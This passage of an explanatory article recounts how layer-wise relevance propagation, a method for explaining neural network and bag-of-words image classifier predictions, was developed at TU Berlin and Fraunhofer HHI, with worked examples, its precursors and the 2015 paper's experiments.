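# The Berlin school of layer-wise relevance propagation: how it began at TU Berlin and Fraunhofer HHI and how it grew

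## What is layer-wise relevance propagation, and who developed it?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining individual outputs of a machine learning model, usually a neural network. It starts from the score the model gave one input, such as a photograph, and passes that score backward through the model's layers until every pixel has a share of it. The shares show which parts of the picture raised the score and which lowered it. LRP belongs to explainable AI (XAI), the research on methods that show people why a model gives its outputs.

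Bach, Binder and colleagues proposed the method for two kinds of image classifier in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, published in the journal PLOS ONE on 10 July 2015. Five of the six authors listed the Technische Universität Berlin (TU Berlin) as an address, and two of those five also listed the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (Fraunhofer HHI), an applied research institute in the same city. The two institutions became the centre of a research school, a group of established scientists and their students who pursue a shared programme over many years.

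### What an image classifier computes

A classifier takes an image's pixel values and returns a score for each category, such as "rooster" or "scooter". A higher score means stronger evidence for that category. In the simplest case there is one category, and a score above zero means the classifier has detected it in the image.

A neural network computes a score from pixels using layers of small computing units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each value from the layer below by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result, called the neuron's activation, goes to the next layer. In many image networks the fixed function is the rectifier, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A neuron that uses it is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Training adjusts the weights and biases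 using labelled examples, and they do not change after training.

Each step in a neural network's calculation is arithmetic that a person could do by hand, but there are too many steps for anyone to see from them why the network reached its answer. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues give the example of VGG-16, a popular image network with 16 layers and 138 million weights, which needs about 15.5 billion elementary operations to classify one image of 224 by 224 pixels.

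The other model in the 2015 paper was the bag-of-words image classifier, an older design that was still winning competitions in the years before the paper. It first computes local features, which are lists of numbers describing the shape, colour or texture of many small regions of a picture. During training, the software groups these features into clusters and keeps a representative of each cluster as a "visual word". For a new picture, it tallies how strongly the regions match each visual word. A kernel method, typically a support vector machine, compares this tally with those of the training images to produce the score. Bach and colleagues thought these models still did well when there were few training images.

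A bag-of-words image classifier has layers even though it has no neurons. It turns pixels into local features, features into counts of visual words, and those counts into a score. LRP can therefore work backward through it, distributing the score first over the visual words, then over the regions that matched them, and finally over the pixels. It divides each region's share evenly among the pixels that region covers.

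### Explaining one prediction

LRP is applied to a trained classifier without changing it, and it needs no labels for individual pixels. Given an image, it calculates how much each pixel contributed to the classifier's score for a category. This contribution is the pixel's relevance, which can be positive or negative. For the category "urban scene", for example, buildings and cars should get positive relevance and trees negative relevance.

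In a linear model, the score is a sum of terms w_i x_i, each a weight times an input value, so the contribution of input i is its own term. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, use this case to distinguish LRP from sensitivity analysis, an older approach that measures how much the score would change if a pixel changed a little. In a linear model the sensitivity depends only on the weight, so a feature can rank high even if it is absent from the picture. In their photographic example of a scooter on an empty street, LRP marks the scooter, while sensitivity analysis marks much of the bare street because a motorcycle-like shape there would raise the score.

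Researchers usually present the result as a heatmap, an image in which each pixel is coloured by its relevance. In the rooster picture that Samek, Arras and colleagues use, the heatmap highlights the head and comb. Bach and colleagues divided all the relevances in an image by the largest absolute value, so that every heatmap used the full colour range. Equally bright spots in two heatmaps may therefore represent very different amounts of relevance. They warned that this scaling can make noise look like evidence when the image contains none of the classes, and suggested using one common scale across many images in such cases.

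### The basic rule

The method's central rule is conservation, which means that relevance must add up to the same total in every layer. The total at the output layer is the score, so the pixel relevances must also add up to the score. Conservation also applies at each neuron, which must pass all its relevance back to the neurons that feed it.

Conservation alone does not determine how to divide the relevance. Bach and colleagues acknowledged this and defined LRP as a set of constraints that different algorithms may satisfy. They also gave an example of a bad algorithm that satisfies conservation by dividing the score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. If contributions of 6 and −1 produce a score of 5, this algorithm assigns them relevances of about 4.3 and 0.7. These add up to 5, but the input that lowered the score has positive relevance.

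The basic rule avoids this by keeping the signs. Take a neuron k and a neuron i in the layer below that feeds it. Neuron i receives from neuron k the share

R_k · a_i w_ik / Σ_h a_h w_hk

where R_k is the relevance of neuron k, a_i is the activation of neuron i, and w_ik is the weight between them. The sum in the denominator runs over all neurons h that feed k. In words, k divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each of them contributed to k in the forward calculation. A neuron that feeds several others adds up the shares it gets from all of them.

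A network small enough to work by hand has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. Let both inputs be 1:

- h1 = x1 + x2 = 2
- h2 = 2x1 − x2 = 1
- output = 3h1 − h2 = 5

The output neuron starts with relevance 5. It received contributions of 6 from h1 and −1 from h2, which add up to 5, so h1 gets relevance 5 · 6/5 = 6 and h2 gets 5 · (−1)/5 = −1, and the hidden layer's relevance also sums to 5.

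LRP then divides each hidden neuron's relevance between the two inputs. The inputs contributed equally to h1, so each gets 3 of its 6. In h2, x1 contributed 2 and x2 contributed −1, for a sum of 1. So x1 gets −1 · 2/1 = −2, and x2 gets −1 · (−1)/1 = 1. In total, x1 gets 3 − 2 = 1 and x2 gets 3 + 1 = 4, which again add up to 5. The share x2 gets through h2 is positive because x2 lowers h2, and h2 lowers the output.

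Biases can keep the relevance of the inputs from adding up to the output. If h1 has a bias of 1, its value rises to 3 and the output to 8. The relevance of h1 is now 9, but a third of that belongs to the bias, so the inputs still end up with 1 and 4, which is 3 less than the output. Bach and colleagues allowed the missing 3 to be either left with the bias or spread over the inputs. They also added a small constant, ε, to the denominator to keep shares from growing without limit when the contributions nearly cancel, and this constant absorbs some relevance too. In practice, conservation is often approximate.

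### Gradient times input

In this example, the relevance of each input also equals the input's value times its gradient, the rate at which the output rises with that input. Substituting the hidden neurons into the output gives 3(x1 + x2) − (2x1 − x2), or x1 + 4x2, so the gradient is 1 for x1 and 4 for x2. Both inputs are 1, so the products are 1 and 4, matching the relevances. If x1 were 2, the gradient would not change, but the relevance of x1 would double to 2.

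This holds for other numbers too. When a ReLU neuron is active and its bias counts as one more input, the denominator in the basic rule equals the neuron's activation. The neuron's relevance also contains that activation as a factor, so the two cancel and leave the chain rule of calculus. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) contains a proof for networks with piecewise linear activations, and *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (2016) contains one for networks built from ReLUs and max-pooling, an operation that keeps only the largest of several values. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) also covers other activation functions. In that paper, the ε version of the rule, with a negligibly small ε, is a chain rule in which the slope of each neuron's function is replaced by the ratio of its output to its input, both of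 which are 1 for an active ReLU.

So on a plain ReLU network, the basic rule gives the same result as multiplying the gradient by the input. In deep networks, gradients become erratic and the heatmaps noisy, which is why Samek and colleagues, in their textbook chapter, recommend the basic rule only for simple functions, such as the topmost layers of a network. Only the other rules that LRP's constraints permit can justify treating it as a separate method. One of these, already in the 2015 paper, treats positive and negative contributions separately. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review from the Berlin school, accordingly presents LRP as one backward pass with a choice of propagation rules.

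### The two founding groups

The Machine Learning Group at TU Berlin is the older of the two. Klaus-Robert Müller, who trained in mathematical physics and computer science, has held its chair since 2006, according to TU Berlin's *Prof. Dr. Klaus-Robert Müller*. The group now has more than 50 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers. Besides explanation, TU Berlin's *Research Profile* lists molecular simulation, probabilistic modelling and wearable brain sensors as research areas.

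Research in Bavaria's *University Structures* describes a German chair (*Lehrstuhl*) as a kind of subdepartment, usually under a single professor, with its own research assistants, doctoral candidates and administrative staff. People who want a doctoral post may have to apply to the professor directly, though the faculty awards the degree. In *Replacing Professorial Chairs with Departments*, Specht, Hof and colleagues (2017) criticise the system for its rigid hierarchies, its many temporary contracts and its slowness to take up new subjects. Gunther defends it in *Ein Lob dem Lehrstuhl!*, published in the weekly *Die Zeit* in December 2021, arguing that permanent money for a core team lets researchers pursue problems of their own choosing without outside grants. Much of the disagreement is about the same fact, that a chair can stay with a subject for a long time.

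Fraunhofer HHI came to machine learning late. It began in 1928 as an institute for research on oscillations and joined the Fraunhofer Society in 2003, according to its *History of HHI*. Its best-known work is in video compression and optical networks. Wojciech Samek founded its Machine Learning Group in 2014, the year he received his doctorate from TU Berlin, according to Applied Machine Learning Days' *Wojciech Samek*. The group later became a department for artificial intelligence, with Samek still in charge.

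Fraunhofer institutes do applied research, much of it for paying clients. According to Fraunhofer, the society has 74 institutes and independent units, and government base funding covers at most a third of its contract research budget. The institutes have to win the rest from companies and public project funders. Fraunhofer's *Finances* gives the share of outside revenue as 71.1% for 2025 and acknowledges the "pressure to acquire contracts".

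Formally, the chair teaches, supervises doctorates and does basic research, while the institute turns research into products and standards for industry. BIFOLD, the Berlin AI centre that Müller co-directs, makes the same distinction between its own basic research and the applied work at HHI. With LRP, the two roles overlapped from the start. The 2015 paper is basic research by ordinary standards, yet Samek and the first author, Sebastian Bach, each listed both TU Berlin and HHI on it.

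This overlap makes it hard to credit the invention to one institution, though HHI has come close to doing so. Fraunhofer HHI's *About Us* counts LRP among the techniques "developed at the institute". Fraunhofer HHI's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* credits its own group together with collaborators from TU Berlin and the University of Oslo, but the 2015 paper lists no Oslo affiliation. Besides the two Berlin groups, it lists the Charité hospital in Berlin, Korea University and the Singapore University of Technology and Design. A later retrospective, Fraunhofer HHI's *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains*, names a team led by Müller and Samek. That fits the author list better, as long as one adds that the paper marks Bach and Binder as equal contributors.

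### Timeline, 2010 to 2026

- **2010:** Baehrens, Müller and colleagues publish a gradient-based method for explaining individual classifications.
- **2013:** A patent application by Binder, Klauschen and Müller on pixel-wise visualisation of bag-of-words features becomes public.
- **2014:** Federal funding of the Berlin Big Data Center (BBDC) begins. Samek founds the HHI group. PLOS ONE receives the LRP manuscript on 19 May.
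- **10 July 2015:** The LRP paper appears.
- **June 2016:** Sebastian Lapuschkin, formerly Bach, and colleagues publish an LRP comparison of older image classifiers and deep networks.
- **May 2017:** Montavon and colleagues publish deep Taylor decomposition, a theoretical basis for some LRP rules.
- **2018:** Federal funding of the Berlin Center for Machine Learning (BZML) begins, with Müller at its head.
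- **2019:** Lapuschkin and colleagues publish their study of "Clever Hans" predictors, models that give right answers for wrong reasons. The two centres merge into BIFOLD, the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data.
- **1 May 2022:** Samek becomes a professor at TU Berlin, an appointment he discusses in BIFOLD's *I want to move beyond purely ‘Explaining’ AI*.
- **4 October 2023:** Fraunhofer HHI announces a new explanation method, developed with TU Berlin and BIFOLD.
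- **2026:** Müller receives the Leibniz Prize of the DFG, the German Research Foundation. DFG's *Prof. Dr. Klaus-Robert Müller* mentions explainable AI among the reasons.

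## What work in Berlin led up to the method?

Müller came to Berlin in 1992, straight after his doctorate, as a postdoctoral researcher at GMD FIRST, an institute of Germany's national research centre for computer science. He built up the Intelligent Data Analysis (IDA) group there and led it until 2008. Sources differ slightly on when the group began. Falling Walls, a Berlin science foundation, says he started it as a postdoc, before he left for a research stay at the University of Tokyo in 1994. Google Research's *Klaus-Robert Müller* says he founded it in 1995, and *Professor Dr Klaus-Robert Müller*, a profile by Leopoldina, the German national academy of sciences, dates his leadership of the group from the same year.

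The institute joined the Fraunhofer Society in 2001 and became Fraunhofer FIRST. Müller taught at the University of Potsdam from 1999 and moved to TU Berlin in 2006, but he kept running the IDA group for another two years. He therefore held a university chair and ran a Fraunhofer group at the same time, well before Samek founded his group at HHI.

### Kernel methods and single predictions

Much of Müller's work in these years was on kernel methods such as the support vector machine, whose score has the form

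f(x) = b + Σ_i α_i k(x_i, x)

where k(x_i, x) measures how similar the new case x is to training case x_i, and training sets the numbers α_i and b. The weights α_i belong to training cases. In a linear model a user can read off one weight per feature, but a nonlinear kernel offers no such list, and a feature that favours a class in one case may count against it in another.

Müller's group applied these classifiers in fields where experts had their own reasons to ask about individual cases. One was brain–computer interfaces, which turn a person's brain signals into commands for a machine. *Klaus-Robert Mueller*, an author page at the computer science journal JUCS, lists a paper on the Berlin interface, which used machine learning to detect brain states specific to each user. This line of work was still funded when LRP appeared. According to the funding statement of Bach and colleagues, a project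 called Adaptive BCI funded Samek.

The group also needed to explain individual predictions in drug discovery, and there it set out the problem in writing. Chemists have to decide how to alter a promising compound, so a prediction that it will damage DNA is of limited use unless they know which part of the molecule causes the damage. The usual tool at the time was feature selection, which ranks features by their usefulness over a whole data set, not for a single prediction. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2010) illustrated this shortcoming with points inside and outside a triangle. Feature selection correctly finds both coordinates equally important overall, but the classification depends almost entirely on one coordinate along two of the triangle's edges. Both coordinates matter only along the third edge and at the corners.

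### The explanation vector

Five of the six authors of the 2010 paper had a TU Berlin address, and one of those five, Motoaki Kawanabe, also worked in the IDA group at Fraunhofer FIRST. Their proposal was to explain a prediction by its gradient. If p(x) is the model's probability that a case x belongs to the positive class, the explanation vector of a particular case x0 is

η(x0) = ∇p(x) at x = x0

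The vector has one entry per feature. The entry's sign shows whether a small increase in the feature would raise the probability (positive) or lower it (negative), and its size shows how strong the effect would be. With more than two classes, the vector is the gradient of the probability that the case does *not* belong to its predicted class, so it points away from that class.

For a Gaussian process classifier, a kernel method that outputs probabilities, they could work out the gradient exactly. With the common kernel exp(−w‖x − x_i‖²), the slope of the underlying score along feature j is

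−2w Σ_i α_i exp(−w‖x − x_i‖²)(x_j − x_ij)

Each training case adds an arrow that points towards the case if its weight is positive and away from it if its weight is negative. Distant cases add almost nothing. The arrows add up to a slope, which a further formula converts into the slope of the probability, taking into account the model's uncertainty at that point.

A support vector machine gives no probability, and its score flattens out far from the training data, so the slope there can point the wrong way. Baehrens and colleagues built a stand-in for such models. They let the classifier label a set of points and placed a small bell curve on each. They estimated the probability of a class at x as the summed height of that class's curves at x, divided by the summed height of all the curves there. They chose the width of the curves so that the stand-in disagreed with the classifier as rarely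 as possible, then differentiated the stand-in. This approach needs only labels, so it works for any classifier. For the same reason, two classifiers that assign the same labels get the same explanations, even if they work differently inside.

The researchers tried the method on three problems. One was to separate *Iris versicolor* from two other species in the classic data set of 150 iris flowers. The method gave the explanations a botanist would expect, which were that *Iris setosa* had petals too small for *versicolor* and *Iris virginica* had petals too large.

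The second problem was telling handwritten twos from eights in images of 16 by 16 pixels. The explanation vector was itself an image, and for many twos it showed the strokes needed to make an eight. Moving a digit step by step along the vector produced the intermediate shapes. Some digits never reached the other class, and the explanations were fainter on test images than on training images. These explanations look like forerunners of LRP heatmaps but differ in showing where ink would change the decision, including places where the digit has none.

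In the mutagenicity experiment, which was the most demanding, the authors described 6,512 chemical compounds by counts of 142 molecular substructures. They trained a Gaussian process classifier on 2,000 of the compounds to predict whether a compound causes mutations, then computed an explanation vector for each of the other 4,512. Chemists had already listed substructures that tend to make a molecule mutagenic, called toxicophores, and others that counteract them. Nine of the ten toxicophores had mostly positive entries in the explanation vectors, and all five counteracting substructures had negative ones. When the authors ranked all 142 features by average entry, the nine toxicophores had a mean rank of 19 and the counteracting substructures a mean rank of 138. The tenth toxicophore ranked 81st, which the authors attributed to how few compounds contained it.

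A global method could also have produced an average of this kind, so the case for individual explanations rested on steroids. Epoxides, a group of oxygen-containing substructures, generally make molecules mutagenic, but toxicologists had known since 1983 that steroids are immune to this effect. The explanation vectors reproduced this exception, with epoxide entries just below zero for almost all steroids and positive for almost all other compounds that contained the group. A comparison group of randomly chosen compounds showed no significant difference from the rest. The vectors also suggested that steroids have a weaker immunity to a second toxicophore, aliphatic nitrosamine. The researchers had not found this immunity in the pharmaceutical literature.

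This is good evidence that the model had learned real chemistry and that the vectors could reveal it. It is weaker evidence that the vectors are faithful to the model, because checking them against known chemistry tests the model and the vectors together.

The paper's abstract also claims that decision trees were the only existing method able to explain individual predictions, but the paper's review of earlier work does not support this. It describes a method by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko (2008) that explained single predictions of support vector machines and neural networks by leaving features out, and one by Lemaire and Féraud (2007) that varied one input of a neural network at a time.

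### Why the LRP authors gave up the plain gradient

Baehrens and colleagues had already noticed that if a case sits in the middle of a cluster, where the probability of its class is highest, the gradient is zero and provides no explanation. They suggested using second derivatives, which show the line along which the prediction changes fastest, but not the direction along that line. Second derivatives do not help where the probability is flat over a whole region.

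Bach and colleagues had a more basic objection to using the gradient. They wanted to know how much each pixel contributed to the score, measured from a point where the score is zero and the classifier is most uncertain. The gradient at the image has no direct relationship to the size of the score, and it does not necessarily point to a nearby place where the score is zero. It may lead to a local peak where the class is still the same.

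For example, the one-feature score f(x) = 4 − x² is positive between −2 and 2. It peaks at 4 when x = 0, where the gradient is 0. At x = 1 the score is 3 and the gradient is −2, so following the gradient uphill leads back to the peak. The nearest point where the score is zero is in the opposite direction, at x = 2.

Their alternative was a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by a straight line drawn through a chosen point. The chosen point is a nearby root x0, where f(x0) = 0, and the relevance of feature d is

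R_d = ∂f/∂x_d (x0) · (x_d − x0_d)

In the example, the root is 2, the slope there is −4, and x = 1 minus the root is −1. The relevance is (−4) × (−1) = 4, a rough approximation of the true score of 3. With many features, the relevances add up to an approximation of the score, unlike the entries of an explanation vector.

The explanation vector is still valid for a chemist who wants to know what to change in a molecule, because the gradient measures the effect of changes. The two approaches also turned out to be closer than the 2015 argument suggests. On a plain ReLU network, the basic LRP rule gives the same result as multiplying the gradient at the image by the input.

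### Scoring the pixels of a tissue image

Müller and Kawanabe had used the Taylor expansion at a root some years before 2015, with Alexander Binder and Frederick Klauschen, whom the LRP paper lists at the Charité hospital. The four are the inventors of *Method and System for the Automatic Analysis of an Image* (Klauschen, Kawanabe and colleagues, 2017), a US patent owned by TU Berlin and the Fraunhofer Society. The US patent office granted it on 31 January 2017, but it goes back to an international application of 14 September 2012. That application claims priority from a European one of 16 September 2011, the date from which patent offices judge whether the invention is new.

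The main application is finding cancer in microscope images of stained tissue. The software cuts the image into overlapping tiles and runs a bag-of-words image classifier on each. The classifier combines several kernels and gives the tile a score from −1 (most certain that cancer is absent) to 1 (most certain that it is present). Tiles must be fairly large because some growth patterns are only visible at that scale and larger tiles make the score more robust. But a large tile holds many cells, and the pathologist cannot tell from a single score which of them were responsible for it.

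Klauschen and colleagues therefore traced the score back to the pixels. They used a Taylor expansion at a root to divide the tile's score among the visual words. They then passed each visual word's relevance to the small regions that matched it, and gave each pixel the average over all regions that cover it. In the resulting heatmap, red marks evidence for cancer, blue marks evidence against it, and green marks little evidence either way. The inventors expected the heatmap to help when experts disagree or a case is borderline.

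They explained that they had not used the explanation vectors of 2010 because a gradient at the point of prediction may never lead to the decision boundary. LRP's developers later gave the same reason. So at least two of the people who published the explanation vector, Kawanabe and Müller, had moved away from it for this purpose within about two years.

An appendix to the patent comes even closer to LRP. It divides the relevance of a visual word among regions in proportion to how strongly each region matched it. If a visual word has relevance 6 and two regions matched it with strengths 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. The stated purpose is to make the relevances of all regions add up to the approximated score, which is conservation. The 2015 paper contains the same rule for classifiers that simply add up the matches. The two differ in the last step. The patent passes a region's full relevance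 to every pixel it covers before averaging, so the pixel total need not match the score, whereas LRP divides the relevance among the pixels.

The priority date applies only to what the first European application contained, so the rule in the appendix may date from September 2011 or from the international application a year later.

The patent does not concern neural networks, as Bach and colleagues pointed out when they declared it as a competing interest. They filed a separate application for neural networks. They also could not simply carry the Taylor expansion over, because the nearest root in a neural network may be an image that looks identical to the original, and the difference between two such images would not explain the network's prediction.

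### Similar work elsewhere

Bach and colleagues credited two teams outside Berlin with what were, to their knowledge, the first visualisations tracing a bag-of-words classifier's score back to the image. One team, Uijlings, Smeulders and Scha, had divided the score exactly among local features for one kernel. The patent lists their paper with a date of 10 May 2011, four months before the patent's own priority date. The Berlin group added a version for a much wider class of kernels and ways of counting visual words.

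For neural networks, the best-known work came from Zeiler and Fergus (2013) and from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013). Zeiler and Fergus projected signals backward through the layers of a convolutional network, the standard type for images, to the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues used derivatives with respect to the pixels and showed that the backward projection of Zeiler and Fergus approximates these derivatives. According to Bach and colleagues, Zeiler and Fergus were reconstructing the input image, while LRP reconstructs the classifier's decision. In practice, the two methods differ in the backward step, where Zeiler and Fergus applied a rectifier to keep the values from becoming negative and LRP weights each share by the signed activations below it so that the total stays the same.

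The closest antecedent, contribution propagation, is less well known. Landecker, Thomure and colleagues, who worked at Portland State University, the Santa Fe Institute and Los Alamos National Laboratory, proposed it in *Interpreting Individual Classifications of Hierarchical Networks*. They presented it at a conference in Singapore in April 2013, thirteen months before PLOS ONE received the LRP manuscript.

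They began with the Berlin gradient and a linear classifier whose two weights are both 2. The inputs (3, −1) and (−1, 3) each give a score of 4, and the gradient is the same for both, although the first feature is responsible in one case and the second in the other. Multiplying weight by input gives contributions of 6 and −2 for the first case and −2 and 6 for the second. Poulin and colleagues had defined contributions in this way in 2006, for classifiers that add up a separate term for each feature. Landecker and colleagues extended the idea to networks with several layers:

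C(i) = Σ_j C(i|j) · C(j)

Here C(j) is the contribution of node j to the classification, C(i|j) is the fraction of j's value that is due to node i in the layer below, and the sum runs over all nodes j that i feeds. For each j, the fractions lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so the contributions have the same total in every layer, although the authors did not state this as a principle. Their classifier had no bias, so this total is the score. The backward pass of LRP has the same structure, with relevance in place of contribution.

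The methods differ in how they set the fractions. The network of Landecker and colleagues had two types of node. One type measured how close its inputs were to a stored pattern, and closer inputs received larger fractions. The other passed on its largest input, and that input received everything. They thought their approach would work for feed-forward networks in general but left convolutions to future work. They gave no rule for the ordinary neuron, which adds up positive and negative terms. The basic LRP rule gives an input that worked against a node a share of the opposite sign, which their method could not do because its fractions cannot be negative.

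Landecker and colleagues also used their method to detect when the network was right for the wrong reasons, a use that later made LRP famous. They trained the network to tell chairs from dalmatians in photographs, and it was right 94% of the time on average. They judged by eye that 5 of 60 test images were classified correctly mainly because of the background. They asked whether high scores on this widely used image collection showed object recognition or only the use of spurious cues. The Berlin groups published their study of such "Clever Hans" predictors six years later.

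The 2015 paper does not cite Landecker and colleagues, and neither paper gives any sign of contact between the groups. Independent invention is plausible because the international patent application became public on 21 March 2013, less than four weeks before the Singapore conference.

### Was LRP the first method of its kind?

BIFOLD's retrospective on ten years of explainable AI calls LRP "the first systematic approach to explaining the decisions of neural networks" and later "the first general method" for doing so systematically. The LRP paper more cautiously presents a general solution to the problem, without claiming that nobody had explained a neural network before.

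Taken literally, the later statement is wrong. Lemaire and Féraud had explained individual outputs of neural networks in 2007, and Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko had done so in 2008. Contribution propagation was systematic in any ordinary sense of the word, with explicit constraints and a formula for each type of node. The word "general" does not make the statement true either, because derivatives are available for any differentiable network, and Müller's own group had presented a method for any classifier in 2010.

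The gradient methods were general, but their values do not add up to the score. Contribution propagation divided up the score, but it had rules for only two unusual types of node. Among these works, the 2015 paper was the first to state conservation as a requirement for layered classifiers in general and to supply rules for ordinary neurons with positive and negative weights. Its authors could then apply these rules to a large image network that others had trained. An earlier example may exist outside this group of papers.

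## How did the 2015 paper come about, and what did it show?

PLOS ONE received the LRP manuscript on 19 May 2014, accepted it on 15 May 2015, and published it on 10 July 2015. The editor was Oscar Deniz Suarez of the University of Castilla-La Mancha in Spain. Bach and colleagues gave no reason for choosing the journal, though three of them, Binder, Müller and Samek, had published a paper on image classifiers there in 2012.

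The text was revised during that year. The published version cites two preprints from December 2014 and gives 1 April 2015 as the access date for several web references. The submission date is therefore only weak evidence that any particular rule or experiment existed by May 2014.

### The six authors

The paper marks Bach, who now publishes as Lapuschkin, and Binder as equal contributors. All six authors helped to design the experiments and write the text. They divided the rest of the work as follows:

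| Author | Affiliations | Theory | Ran experiments | Wrote code for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian Bach | Fraunhofer HHI, TU Berlin | yes | yes | bag-of-words, digits |
| Alexander Binder | TU Berlin, Singapore University of Technology and Design | yes | yes | bag-of-words, ImageNet |
| Grégoire Montavon | TU Berlin | yes | yes | digits |
| Frederick Klauschen | Charité | no | no | – |
| Klaus-Robert Müller | TU Berlin, Korea University | no | no | – |
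| Wojciech Samek | Fraunhofer HHI, TU Berlin | yes | no | – |

Müller later traced LRP to his work with Klauschen on cancer diagnosis. The two were developing software that counts immune cells in images of tumour tissue. In Berlin University Alliance's *Machine learning in medicine must be comprehensible and replicable* (2019), Müller calls LRP "a process we have developed in the project". According to the article, they began to consider machine learning for this purpose about six years earlier, around 2013. Their collaboration must have started before then, because their joint patent on tissue images has a priority date of September 2011.

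The 2015 paper only partly supports Müller's account. The problem of tracing a classifier's score back to pixels arose in work on tissue images, and the bag-of-words half of the paper continues that work. The pathology project is a less convincing origin for the neural network half. None of the paper's experiments uses a medical image, and Klauschen is neither among the four authors credited with the theory nor an inventor on the later patent for neural networks.

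### A definition by constraints

Bach and colleagues described LRP in terms of messages, the amounts of relevance that a neuron passes to each of its inputs. The two main constraints are that a neuron's relevance is the sum of the messages it receives and that the neuron passes all of it on. These constraints conserve total relevance from one layer to the next, because the sum of the messages between two layers equals both the relevance the upper layer passes on and the relevance the lower layer receives.

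The constraints rule out very little. In the conference talk *Explaining deep learning for identifying structures and biases in computer vision*, Binder (2019) gave two trivial ways to make the pixel relevances add up to the score. One gives every pixel the same share, and the other gives the whole score to the first pixel. The 2015 paper already contained a further, optional constraint on ordering. If a neuron's relevance and its summed input are both positive, an input with a larger positive contribution must get at least as much relevance as one with a smaller positive contribution.

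Bach and colleagues left the remaining choices to users and future work, and expected them to depend on the model, the problem or the computing power available. This left room for many later rules. A new way to divide relevance, perhaps for a new type of layer, still counted as LRP if the total relevance stayed the same from layer to layer. Users could also apply different rules in different layers of one network. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) found that a best practice for combining rules in this way had "tacitly emerged", based only on how the heatmaps looked.

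Such an open definition makes LRP as a whole hard to test. A poor heatmap is evidence against the rule that produced it, and researchers can always try another rule.

The definition also places few requirements on the model. A rule needs only the contributions that went into a neuron to divide its relevance, so the function the neuron applies to their sum does not matter at this step and need not have a gradient. One of the paper's bag-of-words classifiers matched image regions to visual words using a ranking whose values change in jumps, and LRP still gave plausible heatmaps for it.

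### Two rules for neural networks

Under the basic rule, input i of neuron k gets the share R_k · z_ik / z_k, where z_ik is the input's contribution and z_k is the sum of all the contributions and the bias. The shares become far too large when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron has relevance 1 and receives contributions of 5 and −4.9. Their sum is 0.1, so the shares are 50 and −49. These add up to 1, as they should, but a minor neuron passes large positive and negative amounts of relevance down the network.

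The epsilon rule keeps the denominator away from zero by adding a small positive number ε to it, or subtracting ε if z_k is negative:

R_k · z_ik / (z_k ± ε)

With ε = 0.9, the denominator in the example becomes 1 and the shares shrink to 5 and −4.9. They add up to 0.1, so the stabiliser has absorbed nine tenths of the relevance. A very large ε would absorb nearly all of it.

The alpha-beta rule limits the shares without this loss. It handles positive and negative contributions separately:

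R_k · (α · z_ik⁺ / z_k⁺ + β · z_ik⁻ / z_k⁻), with α + β = 1

Here z_k⁺ is the sum of the positive contributions and z_k⁻ the sum of the negative ones, each including the bias if it has that sign. Nothing can cancel within either sum. The paper's experiments used α = 2 and β = −1. With these values, the inputs in the example get 2 and −1, which add up to 1. Biases can still absorb relevance.

The user can also choose the two numbers to control how much negative evidence to show. With α = 2 and β = −1, a neuron that has inputs of both signs sends out half as much negative relevance as positive, ignoring biases, whatever the balance of its inputs. The authors thought it reasonable for positive relevance to dominate in networks of rectified linear units, since these neurons are active only when their summed input is positive. Some settings are clearly bad. In the example, α = β = ½, which the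 authors used to illustrate the conservation formula, would give both inputs a relevance of 0.5, including the one that worked against the neuron.

### The Taylor alternative

Both rules need only the image the user wants to explain. The paper's other approach, Taylor expansion, also needs a root, which is a second image with a score of exactly zero.

Bach and colleagues suggested finding a root, a point where the classifier's score is zero, by searching along straight lines from the original image to other images whose scores have the opposite sign. If the classifier is continuous, each line must contain a root. The user could then keep the root with the smallest approximation error or average the results for several roots.

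They did not expect this to work well for neural networks on photographs. The nearest root might look identical to the original, which would give a poor explanation. A root found on a line between two photographs could also give a poor explanation, because even a large collection covers the space of possible photographs so thinly that points on that line may not resemble any real picture.

The paper still used the Taylor expansion for kernels that do not split into one term per visual word, and recommended it for network layers too nonlinear for the other formulas. It also tried the expansion on handwritten digits, explaining a seven relative to a blank image and a two relative to the most similar six. In the second case, the absence of the six's left-hand curve was one piece of evidence for "two".

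LRP avoided the search for a root, but its rules had less theory behind them. The 2015 paper called them heuristic and left open whether there was an analytical justification for making relevance proportional to the contributions. Deep Taylor decomposition later provided one for some rules.

### Shapes and photographs

The experiments began with an artificial task that had a known answer. The researchers trained a bag-of-words classifier on small image tiles, labelling a tile positive if it contained at least one polygon and negative if it contained only circles or nothing. The labels did not include the shapes' positions. The researchers then cut a larger test picture into overlapping tiles, computed a heatmap for each and averaged them. Polygons came out positive, circles weakly negative and empty areas close to zero. The larger local features were 36 pixels wide, which limited the resolution,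 so the colour spilled over the edges of the shapes.

This showed that LRP could locate evidence more precisely than the training labels did, though the case was easy, with simple shapes and no misleading background.

The second bag-of-words experiment used classifiers for the PASCAL VOC 2009 challenge, a competition to recognise everyday objects in photographs. These classifiers used a kernel that does split into one term per visual word, so the relevances added up exactly to the score. The authors showed heatmaps for buses, people, aeroplanes and cats, and commented on what they saw:

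- For "person", faces below the hairline and hands had high relevance. In a picture of a woman facing away from the camera, hair alone did not.
- For "aeroplane", blue sky seemed to count as evidence, which participants in the PASCAL VOC workshops had already suspected. The tail of the plane consistently had negative relevance.
- For "cat", certain fur textures had high relevance, and so did wood and plaster that looked similar.

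The aeroplane and cat heatmaps show early examples of what the Berlin groups later called Clever Hans predictors, classifiers that rely on cues that have little to do with the object. In 2015 these observations were remarks in figure captions about a few pictures. The authors did not alter the sky or the wood to check whether the score changed, so the heatmaps suggested a cause without confirming it.

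### Handwritten digits

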